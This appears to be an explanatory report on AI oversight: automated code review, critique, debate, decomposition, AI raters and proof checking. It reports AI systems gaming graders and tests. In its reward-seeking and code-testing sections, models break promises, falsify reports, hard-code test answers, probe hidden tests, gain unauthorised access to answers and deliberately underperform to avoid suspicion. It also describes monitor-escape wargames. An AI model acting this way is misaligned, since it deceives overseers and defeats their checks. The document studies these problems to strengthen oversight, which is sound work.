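Skipping human review does less harm if the changes that skip it are unlikely to contain serious errors. Meta uses this approach to manage its backlog. Over a year, changes per developer rose by 51% and significant lines per change by 106%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people.

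RADAR first checks whether a change is eligible, based on who or what wrote it and which part of the code it affects. A machine-learning model then estimates the risk that the change will cause a production incident, such as a service failure. An AI reviewer reads the change, and automatic tests run before it enters the codebase. By default, a human-written change qualifies only if its risk score is among the lowest 5%. The limit can rise to the lowest 50% for AI-written changes that come from an approved set of instructions for a narrow task, such as deleting unused code. Each set must have gone 60 days without causing an incident and have a low rate of reverts, and RADAR can approve only a limited number of changes from each set per day.

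Targeting can make a small amount of human review much more effective. As an example of what the risk model aims to do, Adams and colleagues mention flagging 10% of changes while catching 60% of those that cause incidents. If reviewers examine only that 10% and find 60% of the errors in it, they remove 36% of all errors. In the running model with g = 1.2, the gain is 0.77. If they examined a random 10% instead, they would remove only 6% of all errors, and the gain would be 1.13. The gain depends on the share of errors that reviewers see, which targeting can make much larger than the share of output they read.

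RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so these figures do not show that it reviews code better than people do. A fairer test would randomly assign equally risky changes to RADAR or to human reviewers.

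The risk model is also designed to predict production incidents. An error that slowly makes code harder to understand, or a habit that later models might copy from the code, may never cause one. If the risk score is unrelated to such an error, reviewers who read the riskiest 10% of changes will find it no more often than if they read a random 10%. In the example, the error then keeps growing by 13% per round.

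People can check a random sample of the changes that the score rates as safe to find out what it misses. When the volume is large, even a reassuring result leaves considerable uncertainty about the number of missed defects. If careful reviewers found no defects in a sample of 300 changes, the true defect rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, or about 3,300 of the changes that RADAR has merged.

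## Helping people judge work they could not judge alone

Reviewing a well-chosen sample helps only if the reviewer can tell whether the work is sound. As AI systems take on longer and more specialised tasks, fewer people can judge the work unaided, and hiring more reviewers does not help if none of them can recognise the error. Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI work that is too large or too difficult for people to judge alone. In the running model, these methods are meant to raise the detection rate, d. Some also save time, which raises coverage, q.

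All of them assume that judging can be made easier than producing. This is plainly true for some problems, such as finding the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, which is extremely hard even though checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. RLHF relies on a milder version of this advantage. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, point out that people can usually evaluate an answer faster than they can write an ideal one. They expect this to stop helping as models improve, because even experts will be unable to assess the answers reliably. Scalable oversight tries to extend this advantage by giving AI part of the judging.

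### Critique

In critique, an AI model lists possible flaws in an answer and a person decides which are real. The person can check specific complaints instead of searching the whole answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries. Model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers.

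Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that looks for bugs in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and these ratings were used to train CriticGPT. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could tell when a critique missed one.

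CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On errors that ChatGPT had made on its own, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more false complaints as well as more real ones. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer that did not exist.

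False warnings can reduce a reviewer's trust in the critic. Suppose 10 of 100 programs contain a bug, and the critic flags 8 of them along with 18 of the 90 bug-free programs. Only 8 of its 26 warnings are correct, and a reviewer who has dismissed several false ones may dismiss a real one too.

An error therefore gets through if the critic misses it and the person does too, or if the critic raises it and the person rejects the complaint. Suppose the critic raises a share c of errors, the person accepts a share a of those complaints, and the person finds a share u of the remaining errors unaided. Then

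d = c × a + (1 − c) × u

With c = 0.8, a = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the detection rate is 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%. If the critic never raises a certain kind of error, c is 0 for that kind and the detection rate drops to u. It may drop further if the person has stopped looking for anything the critic did not mention. A critique that identifies no flaws is also weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Saunders and colleagues' measurements suggest that even large models may contain information about flaws that they cannot or do not put into a critique.

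### Debate

A person may be unable to tell whether a critic's complaint is justified. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, adds a second AI that argues the other side.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI writes a large code change and another looks for faults in it. The reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A person can now settle the argument by checking which version is installed, without reading the rest of the change.

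Experiments on debate in 2024 gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could see the source text. Kenton and colleagues found that, without this difference in access, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

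Carro and colleagues then tested debate on people, in five experiments with 507 participants. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, whether it was right or wrong, and answered the person's questions. Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could explain.

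Going by the percentages, only about 90 people judged the main debates, so their final accuracy is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. They also started ten points below the people with a single adviser, which left them more room to improve. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct false beliefs than that it makes people reliable judges.

Combining several people's judgements helped more. The accuracy of majority votes rose from 43.1% to 62.5% after the debate, and that of votes weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further. Across the main debates and the group discussions, 61% of all judgements after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those made with at least 85% confidence. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, but just 28% of judgements met that standard.

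An error survives a debate if neither debater notices it, which is more likely when both are copies of one model. It also survives if the judge prefers the weaker argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests whether deliberate rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. It points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises the flaw.

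### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes and one debater is honest. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number has factors, but not what they are. The dishonest debater divides the claim into many smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. At least one of these must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number. If it picks a range at random, it will probably challenge a true claim and lose.

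This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and such arguments arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them. One existing solution requires the debaters to write out a complete argument that a person could check, but this gives up debate's main advantage, that the judge needs to examine only a small part of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different set of rules, with a prover and an estimator:

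1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one claim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a person can judge what remains.

The prover scores points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if the prover correctly identified the direction of that error. Before the last round, the error is the inconsistency between the estimator's earlier and later probabilities. In the last round, human judgement determines the error.

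Suppose that one of ten smaller claims is false and neither side can find it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, most likely a true one, in which case the estimator's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point. The dishonest prover gains very little, even though the estimator never found the flaw.

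An honest prover can also lose under these rules if its argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure fragility with a number, ρ. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An argument with 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn the conclusion. The method may reject such an argument even if it is correct.

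Under the main theorem, an honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument can win against any estimator, and an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's gains without vastly more computing power. The July 2026 version corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. The guarantee is weak for long debates, however. With d rounds of division, the honest prover's guaranteed average score is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and d = 3. A reward that small might be hard to detect in training.

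The proofs also assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. If people share a bias about those claims, the debate can produce a wrong verdict even when both debaters follow the rules.

### Dividing a task into parts

Decomposition can also work without an opponent. An AI divides a task, people judge the parts that need them, and the AI combines the results. This process misses errors that do not appear in any single part. Each part may be correct on its own but contradict another, or the division may leave out the question that mattered.

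Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a study with more than 420 participants. They collected questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception, and had GPT-5-mini answer them. They then compared ways of helping people with the questions where the model was least confident. In one method, decomposition, GPT-5-mini divided each question into an average of about nine subtasks, answered them, and gave people the 20% it was least sure of. It then combined all the answers.

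| Who answered the 122 low-confidence test questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| People given subtasks | 26.3% |
| People without help | 28.4% |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 37.7% |
| People shown GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers | 38.3% |

The average for subtasks was low, but results varied widely by type of question. When the researchers combined people's answers by majority vote, decomposition raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and lowered it by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, though there were only 16 questions of the first type and 12 of the second.

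After decomposition, the answers to all 17 questions about deception were wrong. GPT-5-mini had divided the surface content of the conversations instead of the question about them. For example, if an AI's behaviour might be suspicious in a conversation about gardening, the subtasks dealt with the gardening advice. The people who answered them never had to consider whether the AI was being deceptive. Someone therefore has to check the division itself against the original question.

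### Help when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised their accuracy by ten points. But most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly by itself, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the model got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which chance could explain. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. The suggestions helped most when they reduced the work of checking, for example by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis.

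Xu and colleagues also tried routing each question to either the model or people, depending on which seemed more likely to be right given their confidence. On the full set of 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among people was right 49.9% of the time. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to measure reliably. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78%, but those questions were difficult to identify. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not specialists, and experts might have corrected more of the model's errors.

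AI help worked better in a legal task where people could check each recommendation against a document. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought the case, usually because the other side did not respond. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate that attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes checking each request for a default judgment, although every debt case has more than a dozen requirements. In an audit of 188 debt cases where the court had granted default judgment, 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

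The researchers trained 66 law students and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant gave a recommendation on each requirement and linked it to quotations or tables in the case files. Students had up to ten minutes per case. Across 204 case reviews in each group, average accuracy was about 94% with the assistant and 88% without it. Assisted students also took 26% less time per requirement. At that speed, a court could review about 35% more cases with the same staff, so this kind of help can let people review more work as well as catch more errors in it.

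Some of the improvement came from rejecting fewer valid cases, which matters to the people involved but does not increase the detection rate. Detection improved unevenly. Assisted students caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the request exceeded the original claim, while unaided students caught 11. Assisted students caught 9 of the 11 most serious defects, compared with 8 for unaided students, and 12 of the 19 unproven addresses, compared with 13. They caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some bad recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. The assistant had not written the case files, so there was less reason than in Xu and colleagues' study to expect it to miss the same errors as their author.

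The form of the advice also matters. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) compared two styles of AI advice. The study asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law that each post broke. One group of 150 saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Everyone in the first two groups got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

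| Style of advice | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a reason | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against several laws | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to attribute to chance, but the difference of almost 5 points when it was right could be due to chance. If we take both at face value, arguments for and against produce more correct reports overall when the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time. Below that rate, the single suggestion does better on average and is also faster.

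For a feedback loop, however, the right measure is how often people override the AI's wrong answers rather than their average accuracy, because its correct answers need no correction. Suppose the loop gain is 1.2 without review and reviewers examine 30% of the output. If they correct 46% of the errors they see, the gain falls to 1.03 and errors still grow, whereas correcting 74% lowers it to 0.93 and errors fade. This holds even if the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, although the single suggestion would then give higher average accuracy.

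The balanced style had limits. The AI's most damaging errors were plausible ones, in which it favoured a law close to the correct one. The arguments also did not improve people's written reasons for their reports, or stop them from choosing severe penalties when the AI favoured too broad a law. The main result still fits the debate experiment, in which opposing arguments corrected people's mistakes but a single adviser did not.

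### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

People's abilities change slowly while models improve, so a method that works today may fail against a stronger model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. No people took part. AI models of varying strength played both the overseer and the system under oversight in four games:

- **Mafia:** five villagers try to identify a hidden opponent among them.
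- **Debate:** a judge chooses between two debaters.
- **Backdoor code:** one model hides harmful behaviour in a program and another inspects the code.
- **Wargames:** a simulated AI tries to escape from its monitor.

The researchers rated skill on the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and its opponent's is H, then

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

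An overseer rated equal to its opponent wins half the time, one rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%. These ratings measure skill in one role, which may rise faster or slower than a model's general ability. In the debate game, stronger models were better judges but hardly more persuasive debaters. In the code game, skill at attacking rose faster with general ability than skill at inspecting, mainly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked rather than hiding them better.

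Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher. The success rate was 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoor code and 9.4% for wargames. It was 51.7% for debate, barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

These estimates already include the best use of intermediate models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an opponent of equal general ability, and this advantage shrinks by one point for each point the opponent is stronger. Against a model 400 points stronger, the overseer wins 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each step has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, the chance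 that all the steps succeed falls to 52%, because every step adds another chance to fail.

The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers told models to be deceptive rather than training them to be. Their debate game also assumes that the debaters compete, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge. The exact percentages are therefore weak evidence of how well people would supervise a real system. The clearer lesson is that a small risk of failure adds up when oversight is repeated. If oversight succeeds with 99% probability for each new model and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after 69 models.

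### Use by AI companies

Anthropic has documented using critique in its simplest form in production, where an automated Claude reviewer checks the company's own code. CriticGPT came close to ordinary training work when it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", but this was an experiment and does not show that a laboratory has relied on the critic to train a released model.

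The evidence for debate comes from experiments and proofs. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports promising results from using debate as a training method, but an AI served as judge, and the benefit may not extend to tasks without checkable answers. This evidence does not show whether any laboratory uses debate or formal decomposition to train its released models. Companies publish only part of their training methods, so a lack of public examples would be weak evidence that they do not use these techniques.

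### Shared blind spots in a repeated loop

An AI helper that has the same blind spot as the AI that did the work can raise average detection without raising detection of errors in that blind spot. In the following example, reviewers examine everything, the gain without review is 1.2, and no new errors arrive. The helper raises detection of most errors from 60% to 90%. Detection of errors in the blind spot falls from 20% to 10%, because reviewers who trust the helper search less carefully.

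| Kind of error | Initial number | Gain with unaided review | Gain with aided review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the helper can find | 95 | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Errors in the shared blind spot | 5 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

Average detection at the start is 58% without help and 86% with it. After one round, about 50 errors remain without help and 17 with it. By the fifth round, fewer errors remain without help than with it, and after ten rounds there are about 3 without help and 11 with it. A trial that lasted only one round would have strongly favoured the helper.

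The assumed fall in detection from 20% to 10% is pessimistic. When GPT-5-mini helped people with questions it had answered wrongly, their accuracy did not fall on average. If reviewers had still caught 20% of the blind-spot errors, those errors would have kept fading slowly. But an error whose detection rate starts below the threshold of one sixth will grow unless help makes reviewers better at catching that particular error.

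Training can also enlarge the blind spot, because a model that learns from approvals people gave with an AI's help is rewarded for mistakes that the helper does not point out. CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the same experiments started from the same trained model, so they may well have shared some blind spots. McAleese and colleagues gained partial protection by asking contractors to insert bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts, and by twice replacing that critic with a newer one. This method exposes weaknesses that people can think of, but not errors that neither the contractors nor the critic would recognise.

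A helper from a different model family may have different blind spots, although models that train on each other's output tend to become more alike. Developers can test for a shared blind spot by measuring how often people correct the output when both the worker and the helper are wrong. They need a way to establish the right answer without relying on either model.

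## Replacing the human reviewer with AI raters, tests or proofs

Many training loops no longer leave the final verdict to a person, even one assisted by AI. An AI rater, a model that scores or compares outputs, can replace the reviewer. So can an external check, which is a test, measurement or proof whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. Either can examine everything a model produces, so coverage is no longer a problem. But an AI rater may miss almost all the errors it shares with the model it rates, and a test catches only the errors someone thought to test for.

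### How a few human judgements become millions

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an influential early method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People wrote a short list of principles about harmful answers. A language model answered provocative requests, criticised its answers against a principle, rewrote them and trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, the model produced pairs of answers, an AI rater picked the one that fitted a principle better, and those picks trained a reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but the principles replaced their comparisons for harmfulness.

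*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan and colleagues, used one model as both writer and rater. The model started from a few thousand human-written examples. It then wrote new requests and several answers to each, scored the answers out of five, and trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. Over two such rounds, its answers improved, according to GPT-4, and its scores agreed better with human rankings. The answers also more than doubled in length. AI raters tend to favour long answers, so part of the measured improvement may reflect a preference for length shared by GPT-4 and the model. A model that rates itself can also cheat. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* put models in four flawed training environments, including one with self-evaluation, and found that they often learned to exploit the flaws.

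Leading models are now routinely trained with automated scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses "grader" to mean any automated process that scores a model's outputs. It cites Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which report a new model's test results and risks, as evidence of how models respond to graders. Early in training, versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their work to suit.

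An AI rater multiplies mistakes as well as good judgement. If an ambiguous principle leads the rater to the wrong verdict on 2% of outputs, a million ratings contain 20,000 wrong verdicts, and they probably all err in the same direction.

People can still find such a mistake by reading a sample. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an error that the rater always approves, and a person who reads an affected output notices the error 60% of the time. If people read 5% of the outputs, they remove only 3% of these errors per round, which lowers the gain from 1.2 to 1.16. But after they have read 500 random outputs, there is a 95% chance that someone has noticed the error at least once. They could then improve the rater's instructions, which apply to every output. Better instructions don't always work. In *From Constitutions to Control*, explicit principles against sycophancy did not stop the reward model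 from favouring it.

Naito objects to the idea that AI can verify AI, because a verifier that is only probably right needs verification too. On this view, a person who approves work because an unverified AI passed it certifies something that nobody has reviewed. People can partly answer this objection by checking a sample of the rater's verdicts, which lets them estimate how often it is wrong without repeating all its work. But the estimate covers only errors they can recognise, and a single missed error can have serious consequences in fields such as patent examination or litigation.

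### When raters miss the same errors

Adding a second AI rater seems an easy way to catch what the first one misses. Suppose each of two raters misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they miss the same errors, both miss 20%, and the second rater contributes nothing. In between,

share of errors that both miss = 0.04 + 0.16c

where c is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 leaves 12% of errors undetected, three times as many as independent raters would.

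Whether a rater misses errors at random matters even more over many rounds. If a rater misses a random fifth of all errors, a gain of 1.2 falls to 0.24, and every kind of error shrinks quickly. But if the missed fifth is always the same kind of error, that kind keeps growing by 20% per round, and adding ten more raters that also miss it would not slow its growth.

Human raters share biases too, especially when they work for the same vendor. An AI rater can be much more similar to the model it rates, because it may have learned from the same text or be a copy of that model.

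### Self-preference and preference leakage

A model that rates its own answers tends to favour them. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical question answering, therefore compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gave the same answer. For example, if a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, the model has overrated it by two places.

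All eight judges ranked their own answers more favourably than outside judges did, including judges whose answers rarely came first. Without the scoring guide, seven of the eight still showed this bias. The study also cites earlier work in which self-preference persisted even with fully objective scoring guides, so a better guide is unlikely to remove the bias.

Another precaution, hiding the author's name, offers very little protection. When the researchers revealed which model had written each answer, they expected the bias to increase, but it fell by about 8%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that may explain this. The research connects self-preference with how predictable a text is to the judge, and a model's own phrasing is predictable to it with or without a name attached.

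Using a different model as the judge helps less if it is related to the model being judged. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. All of them favoured their own output, though GPT-4o's bias was relatively small. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, judges were also biased towards another member of the family in nine of the 12 pairings. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show such a bias about 7% of the time, so this result alone is only suggestive. However, *Who Judges Matters* cites other studies that found family bias after adjusting for the quality of the answers, and one in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves.

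Models from different companies can become related through training. Developers often have one model write training examples for another, called the student, and later use the first model to judge the student's answers. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge was clearly biased toward its own student. The bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and it was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. Developers can check a judge's verdict on a factual question against the right answer, but they usually have no such reference for style or tact.

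If a rater prefers the style of its own model family in 55% of comparisons, repeated selection can spread that style as fast as the confident style spread in the earlier curation example. If each new model also becomes the next rater, the preference may strengthen.

Choosing raters from unrelated developers should reduce the overlap in the errors they miss. A developer can measure the remaining overlap by giving the raters work with known errors and counting how often they miss the same ones.

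### Models that learn to please the grader

In the cases so far, the rater's blind spots did not change and the model ran into them by chance. A capable model may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards and aim for that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Watching the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal this, because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that shares the developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

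To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides in which the grader liked one thing and another party liked the opposite. For example, the grader might like single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership liked double ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in how the two copies write code shows whose wishes the model follows. The researchers needed the opposing party because a model might otherwise assume that users wanted whatever the grader wanted.

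The first trials of the method used three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in most tests, although the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four.

Then they applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more strongly at later stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The model's choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

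A more serious test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then forced it to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows the share of runs in which the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

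The gap also widened in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. If the late model believed that graders rewarded honesty, it would break 9% of its promises, compared with 24% for the early model. A developer who relied on that comparison would conclude that training had made the model more trustworthy.

Reading the model's reasoning would uncover some of this behaviour. On tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, the early and late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation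 of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, which suggests that it had got part of its score by modelling the grader.

The o3 results come from one lineage of models without safety training, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is evidence that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

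The variety of training tasks may help explain when models learn to seek reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

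An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, illustrates this reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run allows 10,000 attempts. If they all concern one task, a trick specific to that task can benefit from all 10,000. If they are split evenly across 100 tasks, each specific trick can benefit from only 100, while the general habit of asking what the grader wants can still benefit from all 10,000. The model assumes that this habit improves scores on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as specific skills do. Its author warns against taking the details too seriously before experiments have tested them.

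Developers often add varied tasks to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. If the prediction is right, this may encourage the model to rely on the grader instead. Varied training can also help good behaviour generalise. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether such a model has adopted the traits or has learned that graders reward them.

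### Tests of code

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Whether the program passes does not depend on who wrote it, how familiar its style is, or how confident or flattering the accompanying explanation is.

Testing covers only the chosen inputs. If the tests for a program that recognises prime numbers use 7, 10 and 13, a program that answers "prime" for 7 and 13 and "not prime" for everything else will pass. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AI systems as routinely writing the expected answers to test cases into their code or training on test data to score well.

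Keeping the tests secret makes them harder to game, but a capable model may try to find them. Højmark and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

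Learning to cheat on tests may also make a model more responsive to graders in general. The original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit tests shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

Even when a model doesn't cheat, the value of a test depends on how often the model's work is correct. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones. If half the candidate programs are correct, about 98% of those that pass will be correct. If the task is so hard that only one candidate in 100 is correct, about two incorrect programs will pass for every correct one. A model trained on the accepted programs would learn mostly from mistakes, even though the tests had rejected 98% of the incorrect candidates. Developers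 therefore need stricter tests for harder tasks.

Tests also protect less if the program's author writes them. In *FeatureArc*, coding agents whose own tests passed were barely more likely than average to pass the researchers' hidden tests for new behaviour. An agent that overlooks an unusual case when writing the code is likely to overlook it again when writing the test.

### Machine-checked proofs

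A formal proof can cover every input at once. The author writes a claim and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a program checks each step against fixed rules of logic. The program rejects any invalid step, so the check doesn't depend on the author being careful or honest.

AI has made such proofs far more common. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, have computer-checkable proof code. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A proof checker automatically rejects such an error if the formal proof includes the faulty step. For the remaining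 400 or so manuscripts, people or AI raters have to follow the argument. If each took a week, one expert would need about eight years to read them all.

Software verification has grown in a similar way. Proving that the core of seL4, a secure operating system, was correct took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

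### Whether the theorem states what people wanted

A proof checker can confirm that a claim follows from its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether it is the right claim. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

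One of the proofs that Anthropic describes covers test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip. It establishes that single-threaded programs of this kind cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a dangerous class of faults within those limits, but it does not establish that the programs calculate the right answer or that larger inputs are safe.

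In the running model, a sound proof gives a detection rate of 100% for errors that would violate the theorem and 0% for all others. The human reviewer checks the statement of the theorem instead of the output. This is usually better, because the statement can be much shorter than its proof, and a person who has checked it once doesn't need to read every later version of the program that satisfies it. But a mistake in the statement affects every round, and repeated selection moves the model towards the mistaken requirement, just as it would towards a biased judge's belief.

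If the same AI translates a problem into formal language and then proves the result, it may prove something easier than the original problem, and rewarding finished proofs would encourage this. The person checking the formal statement should therefore not rely on the model's summary of it. The checking program also has to be sound, and the one used at Google DeepMind's simulated conference was not.

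### Which loops can run with little human review

How much review a loop needs depends on what an external check can establish about its output.

| Work in the loop | Possible external check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a fixed theorem | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement matches the question |
| Making a program faster | Timing, plus a proof that its results are unchanged | Whether the code is still easy to maintain |
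| Adding a software feature | Tests that the coding agent did not write and cannot alter | Whether the tests cover unusual cases and the feature meets the need |
| Summarising documents | Comparison of quotations and figures with the source | What the summary leaves out or overstates |
| Giving personal advice | Almost none at the time | Nearly everything |

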